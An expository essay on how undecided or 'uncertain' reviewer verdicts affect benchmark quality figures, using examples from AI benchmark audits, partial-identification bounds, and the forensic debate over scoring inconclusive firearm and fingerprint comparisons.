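Two other benchmarks each had people review 800 items, but divided the work differently. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* presents a system in which AI agents build benchmarks to order. Two reviewers independently checked 50 items from each of 16 such benchmarks. They passed or failed each item on whether it made real use of the supplied text, image or audio, and on whether it tested the intended skill. Any fail from either reviewer failed the item.

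Only seven of the 800 items failed on use of the material and three on the intended skill. The single-objection rule is the strictest one available for two reviewers, so the high pass rates aren't due to a lenient rule. Changing the rule would have made little difference, since the reviewers mostly failed the same items. However, the form had no uncertain label, so the rule couldn't count the doubts of a reviewer who hesitated and then chose "pass".

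People also checked the reference answers to all 3,200 items and judged 98.2% of the items correct. They had help from GPT-6.1-Sol, the model that had built the items, so a reviewer who relied on it might have repeated its mistakes.

Two AI judges, one of them again GPT-6.1-Sol, also scored every item from 1 to 5. A judge could record a missing score for the answer's validity if an unresolved fact prevented a reliable judgement. The instructions ruled out a 3 as a compromise for uncertainty, which keeps uncertain cases from being confused with mediocre ones. But each judge's average covers only its numerical scores, and the final figure is the mean of the two averages. If one judge can't resolve ten of 200 items, those ten affect the result only through the other judge's scores, and if neither can resolve them, they don't affect it at all.

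*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) used two reviewers for only some of the questions it checked. An AI model used government documents to write the benchmark's 8,090 multiple-choice questions about British public health guidance. Pairs of experts reviewed 150 of them, and the whole group of reviewers settled any disagreements. The same experts then reviewed another 650 questions, with one expert per question. They labelled each question good, acceptable or invalid. About 5.5% were invalid (95% interval 4.1% to 7.3%).

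The paired round was sensibly meant to find and correct differences in how people applied the instructions before they worked alone. Harris and colleagues had reason to worry about such differences, because two experts in an earlier trial had sorted 150 questions from a more error-prone version of the benchmark and agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.39. The difficult decisions were how much context a question needs and when a wrong option becomes as good as the keyed one. The final instructions put questions with "some ambiguity" in the acceptable group, so some questions that would be uncertain under another scheme count as valid here.

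The 650 questions with only one label make up 81% of the sample, and no combination rule applies to them. The interval around the 5.5% reflects the choice of questions but not of reviewer. If second reviewers had objected to 20 more of the 650, a single-objection rule would have put the invalid share at 8.0%, above the top of the interval. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* has a second label for every item it sampled, which took 1,600 reviews instead of 950. Harris and colleagues' approach is reasonable for a rough estimate of the share of bad items, but it can't show which of the 650 labels another expert would dispute.

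### What an adjudicated label doesn't tell you

After the trial with 81% agreement, the two experts and a third met as a panel and settled the remaining disagreements, about 28 in all. Every question then had one label, but this doesn't mean the experts agreed completely. The panel members had talked to each other and needed to reach a result, so their final labels can't show whether three other experts, working separately from the panel, would have settled the same questions the same way.

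In the 100-item example, an adjudicator decides 41 items. Suppose a second adjudicator, who hasn't seen the first one's verdicts, would agree with her on three-quarters of them. Using the second adjudicator's verdicts instead would then change about ten items from valid to invalid or the reverse. If equal numbers changed in each direction, the valid share would stay the same, so a team that published only that share wouldn't notice the disagreement, but a team that used the verdicts to delete items would end up with a different benchmark.

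Whether a second adjudicator would agree depends on why the first reviewers didn't settle the item. If they lacked knowledge, as the mathematician did with the topology question, two topologists would almost certainly reach the same verdict. Most experts who read the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer in Humanity's Last Exam would also accept that answer. But two more chemists could easily reach opposite verdicts on the oganesson question, and either verdict would put a confident label on a question that is really ambiguous.

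When Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed their Arabic posts, they overturned nearly a quarter of the labels that both annotators had agreed on. A procedure that sends only disagreements to an adjudicator misses such cases.

A team can measure how stable its verdicts are with little extra work by giving a second adjudicator a random sample of the adjudicated items, mixed with some that were unanimous from the start. The second adjudicator should not see the earlier labels. The team should also publish how many items went to adjudication and keep the original labels, so that anyone who has them can apply a different combination rule and see how many verdicts change. Harris and colleagues did part of this for their trial by reporting agreement from before the panel met.

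## Quality figures and what they are divided by

Once every item has a verdict, a benchmark team usually publishes the share of items that are valid. If some verdicts are still "uncertain", the team has to decide whether those items belong in the total. Suppose reviewers have checked all 500 items in a benchmark and found 360 valid and 40 invalid, with 100 uncertain. The team could report any of these figures:

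- The decided-only rate divides the valid items by the valid plus invalid items. Here it is 360/400, or 90%.
- The all-items rate divides the valid items by all the reviewed items. Here it is 360/500, or 72%.
- The worst-case bounds count the uncertain items first as all invalid, then as all valid. They run from 360/500 to 460/500, or 72% to 92%.

The lower bound always equals the all-items rate, and the upper bound exceeds it by the uncertain share, here 20 percentage points. If the decided labels are correct, the true valid share lies between the two bounds.

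Dividing by all items, including uncertain ones, makes a benchmark look worse when a team reports the share of valid items and better when it reports the share of invalid ones. In this benchmark, 72% of all items were labelled valid and 8% invalid. A reader who sees only the 8% will probably assume that the other 92% are sound, which is the most favourable case possible because it counts every uncertain item as valid.

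### The error in the decided-only rate

Let u be the uncertain share of all items, d the decided-only rate, and q the share of uncertain items that are in fact valid. Decided items make up 1 − u of the benchmark, and a share d of them are valid. The valid items among the uncertain ones add uq, so:

true valid share = (1 − u)d + uq

Subtracting this from d gives the error in the decided-only rate:

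d − [(1 − u)d + uq] = u(d − q)

In the example, u is 0.20 and d is 0.90. If 35 of the 100 uncertain items are valid, q is 0.35 and the true share is 79%, so the decided-only rate is too high by 0.20 × 0.55, or 11 points.

The error is zero if there are no uncertain items, or if uncertain items are valid as often as decided ones. If uncertain items are valid more often, the decided-only rate is too low instead of too high. That could happen when reviewers can spot a broken question in seconds but need hours to confirm a sound one, so the difficult sound questions are left in the uncertain group.

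When most decided items are valid, the decided-only rate can be too high by more than it can be too low. In the example, it can be at most 18 points too high (if none of the uncertain items are valid) and at most 2 points too low (if all of them are).

The all-items rate is too low by uq, which is 7 points here, so it is closer to the true rate than the decided-only rate is. The decided-only rate is closer only when q is greater than d/2, which is 45% here.

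The value of q depends partly on why reviewers chose the label. If a valid item must have a single right answer, then the oganesson question is not valid, and for a group of such questions q is zero and the all-items rate is exactly right. The topology questions that a mathematician in another field couldn't judge may well be valid as often as any others. Readers can't estimate q from a review that mixes the two kinds without recording which is which.

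Leaving out uncertain items can also reverse a comparison. *PertReason* (2026) is a benchmark that asks models to explain how an intervention changes a cell. Its reference answers are paths of molecular interactions. A biologist searched the literature for evidence on 160 of them, 80 for each of the two kinds of intervention the benchmark covers. Of these, 93 were supported and 62 were uncertain, and the table counts the other five as invalid.

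| | Supported | Uncertain | Other | Decided-only rate | All-items rate | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of intervention | 58 | 18 | 4 | 93.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% to 95.0% |
| The other kind | 35 | 44 | 1 | 97.2% | 43.8% | 43.8% to 98.8% |
| Both | 93 | 62 | 5 | 94.9% | 58.1% | 58.1% to 96.9% |

The decided-only rate is higher for the kind of intervention where the biologist could confirm fewer than half of the answers. That rate, 97.2%, is calculated from only 36 of the 80 answers, which a reader couldn't tell from the percentage alone. *PertReason* avoids this problem by reporting its results as shares of all 160 answers. The bounds for the two groups overlap, so the audit doesn't show which group of answers is more accurate.

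### Where the bounds come from

The economist Charles Manski developed the general theory of such bounds from 1989 onwards. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not a single value. In *Inference with Imputed Data*, Manski (2022) splits an average into a part for people whose answers are known and a part for those whose answers are missing, as the formula above does for items. Setting the average of the missing answers to its lowest and then its highest possible value gives the bounds.

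Reviewing more items in the same way doesn't narrow the gap between the bounds. If reviewers checked 5,000 items and left 1,000 uncertain, the bounds could still be 72% and 92%. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but the gap comes from missing verdicts, and each new batch of items adds more of them.

Anyone who reads the decided-only rate as the quality of the whole benchmark assumes that q equals d. Statisticians call the general form of this assumption "missing at random". Manski points out that nobody can test it with the available data, because the test would need the missing values. The assumption is still common. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which studies poverty in Australia, calls a version of it implausible for people who don't answer voluntary surveys, but notes that survey designers usually build it into their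 weights.

The main objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of surveys with missing answers in 1954. By 1977 Cochran had become less enthusiastic about it because the possible errors were so large, as Manski recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) raises a related objection, that bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero and so leave open whether the treatment helps or harms. A benchmark team could likewise object that a range of 72% to 92% covers both a benchmark it would be proud of and one it would have to repair. In the review that left 689 of the 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam uncertain, the bounds on the share of valid items are almost 28 points apart.

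Manski replies that wide bounds accurately reflect how little the researchers know. His Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. On this view, the 90% looks more informative than the range from 72% to 92% only because it depends on a guess about 100 items.

That is a good answer to someone who prefers the 90%, but it doesn't help a team make a decision. Even wide bounds can settle some of the team's questions. If its standard is that at least 70% of items must be valid, this benchmark passes whether or not the uncertain items are valid. A rival benchmark with bounds of 50% and 65% certainly has a smaller share of valid items. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* likewise notes that wide bounds do not rule out comparisons between populations.

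The bounds are also sometimes narrow. *Bounding MrP* (2026) suggests that political scientists rarely use partial identification because they expect uninformative ranges. It calculated bounds on local public opinion for Swiss referendums and for same-sex marriage in the United States, where detailed census data were missing, and found them narrow in both cases. Two cases can't show that this is typical, but a benchmark team can calculate the width of its own bounds, which equals the share of items labelled uncertain. If 2% of items are uncertain, the bounds are 2 percentage points apart.

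Modest assumptions can narrow the range further:

- If uncertain items are valid no more often than decided ones, the decided-only rate becomes the upper bound, and the range is 72% to 90%.
- If between 20% and 60% of the uncertain items are valid, the range is 76% to 84%.
- If 30 of the 100 uncertain labels have a cause unrelated to the item, such as a page that failed to load, the team can leave out those 30. The range for the other 470 items is 360/470 to 430/470, or 77% to 91%.

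The last of these follows a method in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV in Malawi. Some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved house, and the researchers treated those reasons as unrelated to infection. The method works only if someone has recorded the reasons. A reviewer running out of time wouldn't count as an unrelated reason, since that happens more often on difficult items.

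When a team needs a single number and has no basis for any assumption, Manski suggests the midpoint of the bounds, 82% in the example, because it minimizes the largest possible error. That error is 10 points for the midpoint and 18 for the decided-only rate.

### Following up some of the uncertain items

It is better to find out about q than to assume something about it. Suppose the team draws 40 of the 100 uncertain items at random and gives them a stronger review, perhaps by a specialist with a full day for each item. She settles all 40 and finds 14 valid. The estimate of q is 14/40, or 35%, and the estimated valid share is:

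0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.79

The 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way. It is small because any error in q affects only the uncertain fifth of the benchmark. The specialist's 35% could easily be off by 11 or 12 points, but multiplying that error by 0.20 reduces it to a little over 2. With a follow-up of 20 items, the margin would have been about 4 points, and with 10 items, about 6.

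These margins apply to a benchmark of exactly 500 items. If the 500 were a random sample from a much larger benchmark, the margin for the larger benchmark would be about 4 points with 40 follow-up items.

The follow-up items must be a random sample, because the 40 items may otherwise differ from the 60 that nobody followed up. Suppose again that 35 of the 100 uncertain items are valid, but this time the specialist picks the 40 that look quickest to check. Confirming an answer that appears in a textbook is quick, while showing that no source supports an answer can take days, so her 40 might include 28 of the 35 valid items. She would then estimate q at 70% and the valid share at 86%, although the true valid share is 79%, and her margin of error would not reflect the mistake.

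Without random selection, the team could use the 40 new verdicts only to narrow the worst-case bounds. Of those 40 items, 14 were valid, so the benchmark has 374 items known to be valid and 60 still uncertain, which puts the bounds at 75% and 87%. Random selection justifies replacing that 12-point range with an estimate of 79%, with a margin of 2 percentage points.

Manski distrusts the missing-at-random assumption almost everywhere, but he makes an exception for ideal randomised experiments, in which chance alone decides which outcomes go unobserved. The same is true of the 60 remaining items if the follow-up items are chosen at random. His exception requires that nobody drops out, which here means that the specialist must settle every item she receives. If she finds 14 valid and 21 invalid but can't settle five, q could be anywhere from 35% to 47.5% even before sampling error, and the estimate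 becomes a range from 79% to 81.5%, which is still much narrower than the original 20 points.

The margin of error also depends on the decided labels being correct. If one in twenty of the 360 "valid" labels is wrong, the true share is 3.6 points lower than reported, a difference larger than the margin itself. A team with time for 60 stronger reviews could reasonably use 20 of them to check randomly chosen decided items.

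*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports a large follow-up of this kind, although it covers claims in AI-written research rather than benchmark items. A first audit on a fixed budget could not verify 198 records of such claims. An expanded review found that 135 were supported and 35 had drifted from their evidence, and left 28 unresolved. Here q was therefore between 68% and 82%, about twice the 35% in the invented example.

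The probable reason is that many claims were uncertain only because the first audit lacked evidence. In a check of 20 selected records, for instance, five became supported after somebody recovered files from the original computer runs. Recovering files doesn't make an ambiguous exam question clear, so there is little reason to expect such a high q for benchmark items. Even within this study, the share that turned out to be supported was 85% for one system and 66% for the others, so a team can't safely use a q from someone else's review.

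### The chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reviewed text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using a mixture of human experts and AI analysis. The review prompted the check by Phan and colleagues. FutureHouse classed 51.3% of the answers as supported by published research, 29.3% as contradicted by it and 19.3% as nuanced. The smallest number of questions that gives all three percentages is 150, so the counts were probably 77, 44 and 29.

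| | Probable count | Share of all questions | Share without the nuanced ones | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 77 | 51.3% | 63.6% | 51.3% to 70.7% |
| Contradicted | 44 | 29.3% | 36.4% | 29.3% to 48.7% |
| Nuanced | 29 | 19.3% | Left out | |

Dropping the nuanced questions raises both the supported share and the contradicted share, because both are then divided by a smaller total. Using the same labels, someone defending the benchmark could report that 64% of the answers are supported, and a critic could report that 36% are wrong.

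FutureHouse's own headline figure, 29%, is a share of all the questions. This was the more cautious choice for a critic, since it amounts to counting every nuanced question as not contradicted. Still, someone who read about the figure in The Decoder would naturally conclude that the other 71% of the answers were fine, when FutureHouse found support for only 51%.

The effect of leaving out the nuanced questions depends on what "nuanced" means. If half of them are valid, the decided-only rate of 63.6% is less than 3 points too high. If their answers depend on unstated assumptions, none of the questions is valid under a strict definition, and the rate is 12 points too high.

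FutureHouse reported the contradicted share as 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 points. For a sample of 150, however, 3.7 points is one standard error. Unless the 150 were most of the questions available, the 95% margin would be about 7 points, giving a range of roughly 22% to 37%. Even the wider margin covers only sampling error and leaves out the nuanced group, which could add as much as 19 points to the contradicted share.

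"Contradicted" also does not always mean that the answer is wrong, though in one of FutureHouse's examples there is good evidence that it is. The question asks how long a single-dose ampule may be used after being punctured in a sterile environment, and the reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant American pharmacy standard as giving that limit only for vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed.

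Another example asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the reference answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this and cited a study of the stomachs of snakeflies and their relatives, which detected aphids and sometimes pollen but no nectar. A cautious reviewer might well label this question uncertain, because an obscure paper could contain the observation the question's author had in mind. Moving questions like this out of the contradicted group would lower the 29.3% and widen the bounds.

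### Disputed answer keys in MMLU

In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve models chose the same answer on 69 questions where the key had a different one. The researchers could resolve 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63.

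In one of the 69 items, the question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key lists both as falling. All twelve models gave the standard textbook answer, which is that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The purchase adds exactly as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Here the uncertain items make little difference. The decided-only rate of wrong keys is 63/63, or 100%, and the bounds are 63/69 and 69/69, or 91% and 100%. The evidence doesn't establish that all the disputed keys were wrong, since the six unresolved questions are probably the ones whose keys were easiest to defend. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already identified 34 of the 63 errors. Yue and Vance checked the other 35 questions themselves, finding 29 keys wrong and leaving six unresolved. For those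 35, the bounds are 83% and 100%.

The error rate depends far more on how the researchers chose the 69 questions than on the six they left unresolved. It applies only to the selected questions, just as OpenAI's figure applies only to the tasks it picked out of SWE-bench Verified. The questions with wrong keys in this set make up between 1.2% and 1.3% of all 5,406.

Other studies show how much selection by model failure can raise the rate:

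- *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used 50,000 questions about photographs, each with answers from ten people. It called an official answer disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. That was true of 13% of all the questions and 53% of those that every model failed.
- *From Small to Large* (2026) had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer keys of difficult medical questions. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed (61%), but for only 60 of the 445 on which the four best models disagreed (13%).

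The medical figures also merge wrong keys with ambiguous questions, and the total of 65 doesn't show how many of each there were.

Choosing questions that models get wrong doesn't always raise the share of disputed answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also looked at AdVQA, a dataset of questions that models had answered incorrectly, and found a smaller share there than among the ordinary questions. The AdVQA questions came from different writers and used different images, which may explain the result.

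*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports carefully on a selected set of 27 answer keys for questions about contracts and other specialised documents. Its researchers found ten supported, 14 invalid or lacking enough source material, and three borderline. The decided-only rate is 42%, with bounds of 37% and 48%, but 17 of the 27 were targeted for review, and the researchers state that the set isn't a random sample of their questions. They also left 24 of an original 80 questions unresolved because neither of two models had found a unique answer that the source supported. They did not count these as wrong keys, which is fair as long as they aren't counted as right either.

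Yue and Vance's comparison allows a rough estimate of the number of wrong keys in their whole set of 5,406 questions. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys, and the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of those (40%), so the other 51 known errors are outside the 69 disputed questions. Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 old ones gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%.

If the models unanimously disagree with 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 to 69 wrong keys in the disputed set imply a total of about 158 to 173, or around 3%. This is probably an underestimate. The errors that earlier experts found are likely to be the more obvious ones, which models should also be better at spotting, so 40% is probably too high for the errors nobody has found. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, but it counted faults such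 as missing context as well as wrong keys.

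## Whether an undecided verdict should count as an error

A reviewer who labels an item uncertain has given neither a right nor a wrong verdict. Forensic scientists have argued since about 2019 over how to score the same kind of answer. Their examiners compare two bullets, fingerprints or handwriting samples, and can answer that the two have the same source, that they have different sources, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The scoring has legal consequences, because the US Supreme Court told judges in 1993 that they should ordinarily consider a technique's error rate before admitting it as evidence. In a single study, that rate can be below 1% or above 60%, depending on how researchers count the inconclusive answers.

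### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can count an examiner's errors only if they know which gun fired each bullet, so they collect the test material from guns under their control. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) tested 228 examiners from American crime laboratories with cartridge cases, the metal casings that a pistol ejects. The cases came from 28 pistols of two models. Each examiner received eight comparisons. In each, a single pistol had fired three cases, and the examiner had to work out whether it had also fired a fourth. The same pistol had fired all four in about half of the comparisons, so examiners couldn't succeed just by looking for the closest match, as they could in many earlier tests.

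The examiners compared microscopic marks that a gun leaves on the metal. Enough agreement leads to an identification (same gun), and enough disagreement to an elimination (different guns). They made 1,811 decisions:

| Examiner's decision | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 59 | 323 |
| Elimination | 1 | 572 |
| Total | 911 | 900 |

Medical researchers use the same three-by-two table for diagnostic tests, as Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021) note in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*. A patient either has a condition or doesn't, but the test can come out positive, negative or uninterpretable. Because uninterpretable results have their own row, researchers can publish the counts without first deciding whether those results are right or wrong.

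Examiners made 382 inconclusive decisions (21.1% of the total). When these are excluded, the true-positive rate, which is the share of same-gun comparisons that examiners identified, is 99.9%, and the true-negative rate, the share of different-gun comparisons that they eliminated, is 99.1%. Including the inconclusive decisions in the totals lowers the rates to 93.4% and 63.5%.

The error rates depend on the scoring too. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, discuss four ways to count an inconclusive answer on the scale used by AFTE, the association of American firearm examiners. Applied to the counts above, they give these error rates:

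| Inconclusive answers | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Counted as correct | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Counted as errors | 6.6% | 36.4% |
| Counted as eliminations | 6.6% | 0.6% |

In the last row, an inconclusive answer counts as a failure to link the suspect's gun to the crime, which is an error only if that gun was used.

### Why different guns produce more inconclusive answers

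Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 6.5% of the same-gun comparisons and 35.9% of the different-gun ones. Guyll and colleagues suggest that agreement may be easier to see than disagreement. Another reason is that examiners treat agreement as stronger evidence than disagreement. They assume that every gun leaves unique marks, so enough agreement justifies an identification, but wear, debris, different ammunition or deliberate alteration can make one gun leave different marks. Some laboratories therefore forbid examiners to eliminate a gun based on fine marks alone.

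In this study, 18% of the examiners never made an elimination. They identified every same-gun comparison and answered "inconclusive" for every different-gun one, so in practice their "inconclusive" meant "different". Each made about four different-gun comparisons, so together they gave roughly half of the 323 inconclusive answers to these comparisons. The other examiners were still inconclusive on about 22% of different-gun comparisons and 8% of same-gun ones, so a refusal to eliminate only partly explains why inconclusive answers were more common for different-gun comparisons.

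An inconclusive answer is therefore informative. Examiners gave it more than five times as often when the guns were different, as they usually are when the suspect is innocent. Jurors will miss this if they take "inconclusive" to mean that the test revealed nothing.

Fingerprint examiners show the opposite pattern. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, reanalysed a 2011 study in which examiners reached no conclusion on 63% of same-finger comparisons and 29% of different-finger ones. So we can't assume that undecided answers lean the same way in every field.

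### Inconclusive answers as potential errors

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich hold that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake, because an examiner's task is to report what the evidence justifies. In *Continued confusion about inconclusives and error rates* (Scurich and Dror, 2020), they describe a cartridge case run over by dozens of vehicles and then left in a sewer for months. If it has no usable marks left, "inconclusive" is the only correct answer, even though a particular gun fired it. By the same reasoning, "inconclusive" is wrong when the marks are good enough for a conclusion.

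Scurich and Dror add that examiners who reach different conclusions about the same evidence can't all be right. A study that keeps inconclusive answers in the total but never counts them as errors effectively treats them all as correct. In one earlier study of cartridge cases, that method gave a false-positive rate of 1.0%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers gave 1.5%, and counting them as errors would have given 35%. To find out which inconclusive answers are errors, Scurich and Dror want studies to include material with too little information for a conclusion, which a panel of independent experts could identify in advance.

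Biedermann and Kotsoglou object that this replaces a fact with an opinion. Two cartridge cases either came from the same gun or didn't, and the researchers know which. An unclear pregnancy test doesn't create a third state between pregnant and not pregnant. They also deny that there is only one proper conclusion to draw from the marks on a cartridge case. An examiner has to decide how much risk of a false identification is acceptable, and two competent people may decide differently.

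The disagreement is clearest in a hypothetical case from two critics, Weller and Morris. A panel decides that a comparison should be inconclusive, but most examiners in the study conclude that the same gun fired both cartridge cases, and it did. The proposal would count the majority's answer as an error even though it was true. Scurich and Dror reply that an examiner who tosses a coin may also be right, without any justification.

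That point is fair for a single examiner, but coin tosses wouldn't reliably produce a correct majority. If most of a large group identify the gun, it is more likely that the panel underestimated the marks. Scurich and Dror accept that if the majority's answer was justified, the examiners who said "inconclusive" were in error. But their proposal offers only further expert judgement to decide which group was justified.

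### Leaving inconclusive answers out

Arkes and Koehler (2021) take nearly the opposite position. They argue that an inconclusive answer is a statement that the available evidence is insufficient. No known fact about the guns can make that statement true or false, so it shouldn't be scored as correct or incorrect. They use signal detection theory to model an examiner as having a sense of how similar two samples are, with one threshold for identification and another for elimination. Inconclusive answers fall between the two.

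Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, recalculated a handwriting study's error rate without the inconclusive decisions. Examiners had made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers and wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer 114 times, a rate of 3.1%. Leaving out the 547 inconclusive decisions raises the rate to 3.6%. The difference is small because only about 15% of the decisions were inconclusive.

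Leaving out inconclusive answers lets examiners choose which comparisons count. Guyll and colleagues imagine two techniques, each tested on 100 same-source comparisons. One identifies all 100. The other identifies one and is inconclusive on the other 99. If researchers leave out the inconclusive answers, both techniques have a true-positive rate of 100%. *A call for open science in forensics* points out that in real studies, too, an examiner's thresholds directly affect how accurate she appears.

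Arkes and Koehler are right that "inconclusive" makes no false claim about the guns. The error rate that excludes inconclusive answers is a sound measure of how often a definite conclusion is wrong, which is what a juror who has heard one wants to know. Presenting this rate as the accuracy of the whole technique is misleading.

### Separate rates for the examiner and the process

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas distinguish two error rates. The "examiner error" rate counts an "inconclusive" answer as correct, because AFTE's rules allow it and an examiner who follows them has made no mistake. The "process error" rate counts it as an error, because a court wants the whole process to establish whether the gun was used, and an inconclusive answer fails to do that, whatever the cause.

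The examiner error rate and the process error rate can differ greatly. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes a study, initiated by the FBI, in which 173 volunteers compared bullets and cartridge cases. For bullets from different guns, the examiner error rate was 0.7% and the process error rate was 66.2%.

A reader who has both rates can work out the full three-by-two table in percentages, but can't work out the size of the inconclusive group from either rate alone. In this example, 0.7% of the decisions were false identifications, 65.5% were inconclusive and 33.8% were correct eliminations.

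The process error rate is easy to misuse, though, because it depends on how difficult the test material was. Adding a hundred ruined bullets to a study raises the rate even though no examiner has become worse. Luby and Kadane imagine one comparison that every examiner found inconclusive and another that one examiner found inconclusive and the rest got right. Each inconclusive answer counts equally as a process error, but only the second case suggests that an examiner missed something.

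CSAFE, the American forensic statistics centre where Hofmann and her colleagues did this work, reports that training, location and laboratory policy also affect how often examiners reach an inconclusive verdict. Studies from the European Union and Britain provide some evidence that the imbalance between same-gun and different-gun comparisons can be fixed.

### Inconclusive answers as missing data

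Survey statisticians face a similar difficulty when people skip a question. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) treats a forensic study as a sample that should represent everyday casework. Inconclusive answers can bias the study's results if examiners give them for the comparisons they would be most likely to get wrong.

Examiners have a reason to answer "inconclusive" in a study, because they know that they are being tested and that their profession's reputation depends on the results. A false identification counts against them, while an inconclusive answer usually doesn't. In casework, where other information about a suspect may push them towards a match, the same examiners might make the identification. Inconclusive answers can therefore cast doubt on a low error rate even if they aren't errors. Dorfman and Valliant conclude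 that such studies can only put bounds on the potential error, which are 0.7% and 66.2% for the different-gun bullets in the FBI's study. The same kind of worst-case bounds apply to uncertain benchmark items. According to Luby and Kadane, American guidance for diagnostic tests effectively uses the same two extremes.

In the FBI's study, some examiners also received the same bullets twice. They chose the same category again for 79% of same-gun comparisons and 65% of different-gun ones. Such frequent changes suggest that "inconclusive" often doesn't reflect a fixed limit in the evidence, and that an examiner could easily give a different answer in casework.

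But this doesn't show which way casework would move them. Luby and Kadane mention the opposite possibility, that examiners take more risks in an experiment because nobody's liberty is at stake. The comparison with surveys is also imperfect, because someone who skips a question about her income does have an income, whereas an examiner with a ruined bullet may have no further opinion to give. If she would also answer "inconclusive" in casework, her answer isn't missing data.

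Dorfman and Valliant propose that managers mix test cases into ordinary casework without telling examiners which cases are tests. This would settle the matter for any laboratory that adopted it, and some laboratories have begun to do it on a small scale.

### Following the method and the method's performance

Swofford, Lund and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, argue in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024) that much of the dispute comes from merging two questions. One is how well a method distinguishes same-source from different-source evidence, which they call method performance. The other is whether the examiner followed the method, which they call method conformance.

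Performance can only be judged against the truth, and an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the truth, so the answer is neither correct nor incorrect. Conformance depends on the method's criteria. Suppose a laboratory's rules require a certain number of clear matching features for an identification. If a fingerprint has fewer, "inconclusive" is appropriate, and an identification is inappropriate even if it happens to be true. If the print meets the criteria, "inconclusive" is inappropriate. This distinction keeps the persuasive part of Dror and Scurich's argument, that an examiner can be wrong to withhold a conclusion, without adding a third kind of truth.

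To report performance, Swofford and colleagues want researchers to publish the whole table of outcomes instead of an error rate. They give two invented methods as an example:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method A, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method B, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method B, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

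Methods A and B both have a false identification rate of 1% and a false elimination rate of 1%. But Method A is four times as likely to give an inconclusive answer when the sources are different as when they are the same, and the reverse is true of Method B. The error rates alone don't show this difference.

The proposal's weakness is that judging conformance requires written criteria, and many examiners rely on trained judgement instead. Swofford and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories without detailed procedures will struggle to show that their results come from a reliable method. Nobody can say whether an inconclusive answer from those laboratories was appropriate, so for now the dispute over whether to count such answers as errors continues.

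### How much comes from the examiner

To decide whether an inconclusive answer should count as an error, Luby and Kadane look at the pattern of such answers across a whole study. Suppose eight examiners each judge the same four comparisons, and a quarter of all their answers are inconclusive. If two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, the cause is the examiners. If all eight answer "inconclusive" on the same comparison and on no other, the cause is the test material.

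To measure where a real study falls between these extremes, they work out the share of inconclusive answers for each examiner and for each comparison, and then how much those shares vary:

r = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between comparisons)

In the first version, the examiners' shares are 100% or 0% while every comparison has a share of 25%, so r is 1. In the second, r is 0. Luby and Kadane treat a proportion r of the inconclusive answers as failures and add them to the outright errors:

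failure rate = (errors + r × inconclusive answers) / all answers

Real examiners usually see different sets of comparisons, so someone who happened to receive difficult ones would look overcautious. A second version of the calculation corrects for this with a model from educational testing. Each examiner i has a tendency θ to reach a conclusion, each comparison j has a tendency ζ to allow one, and

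probability of a conclusion = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ + ζⱼ))

The ratio then uses the variances of θ and ζ. For the different-finger comparisons in the fingerprint study, r was 0.20, and the failure rate was 4.2%, compared with a reported error rate of 0.1%. For different-gun bullets in the FBI's study, r was 0.87 among examiners who made at least some eliminations from fine marks. Their failure rate was 50.7%, compared with a reported error rate of 0.8%. The firearm examiners therefore varied much more than the fingerprint examiners in how readily they answered "inconclusive", at least relative to the variety of the test material.

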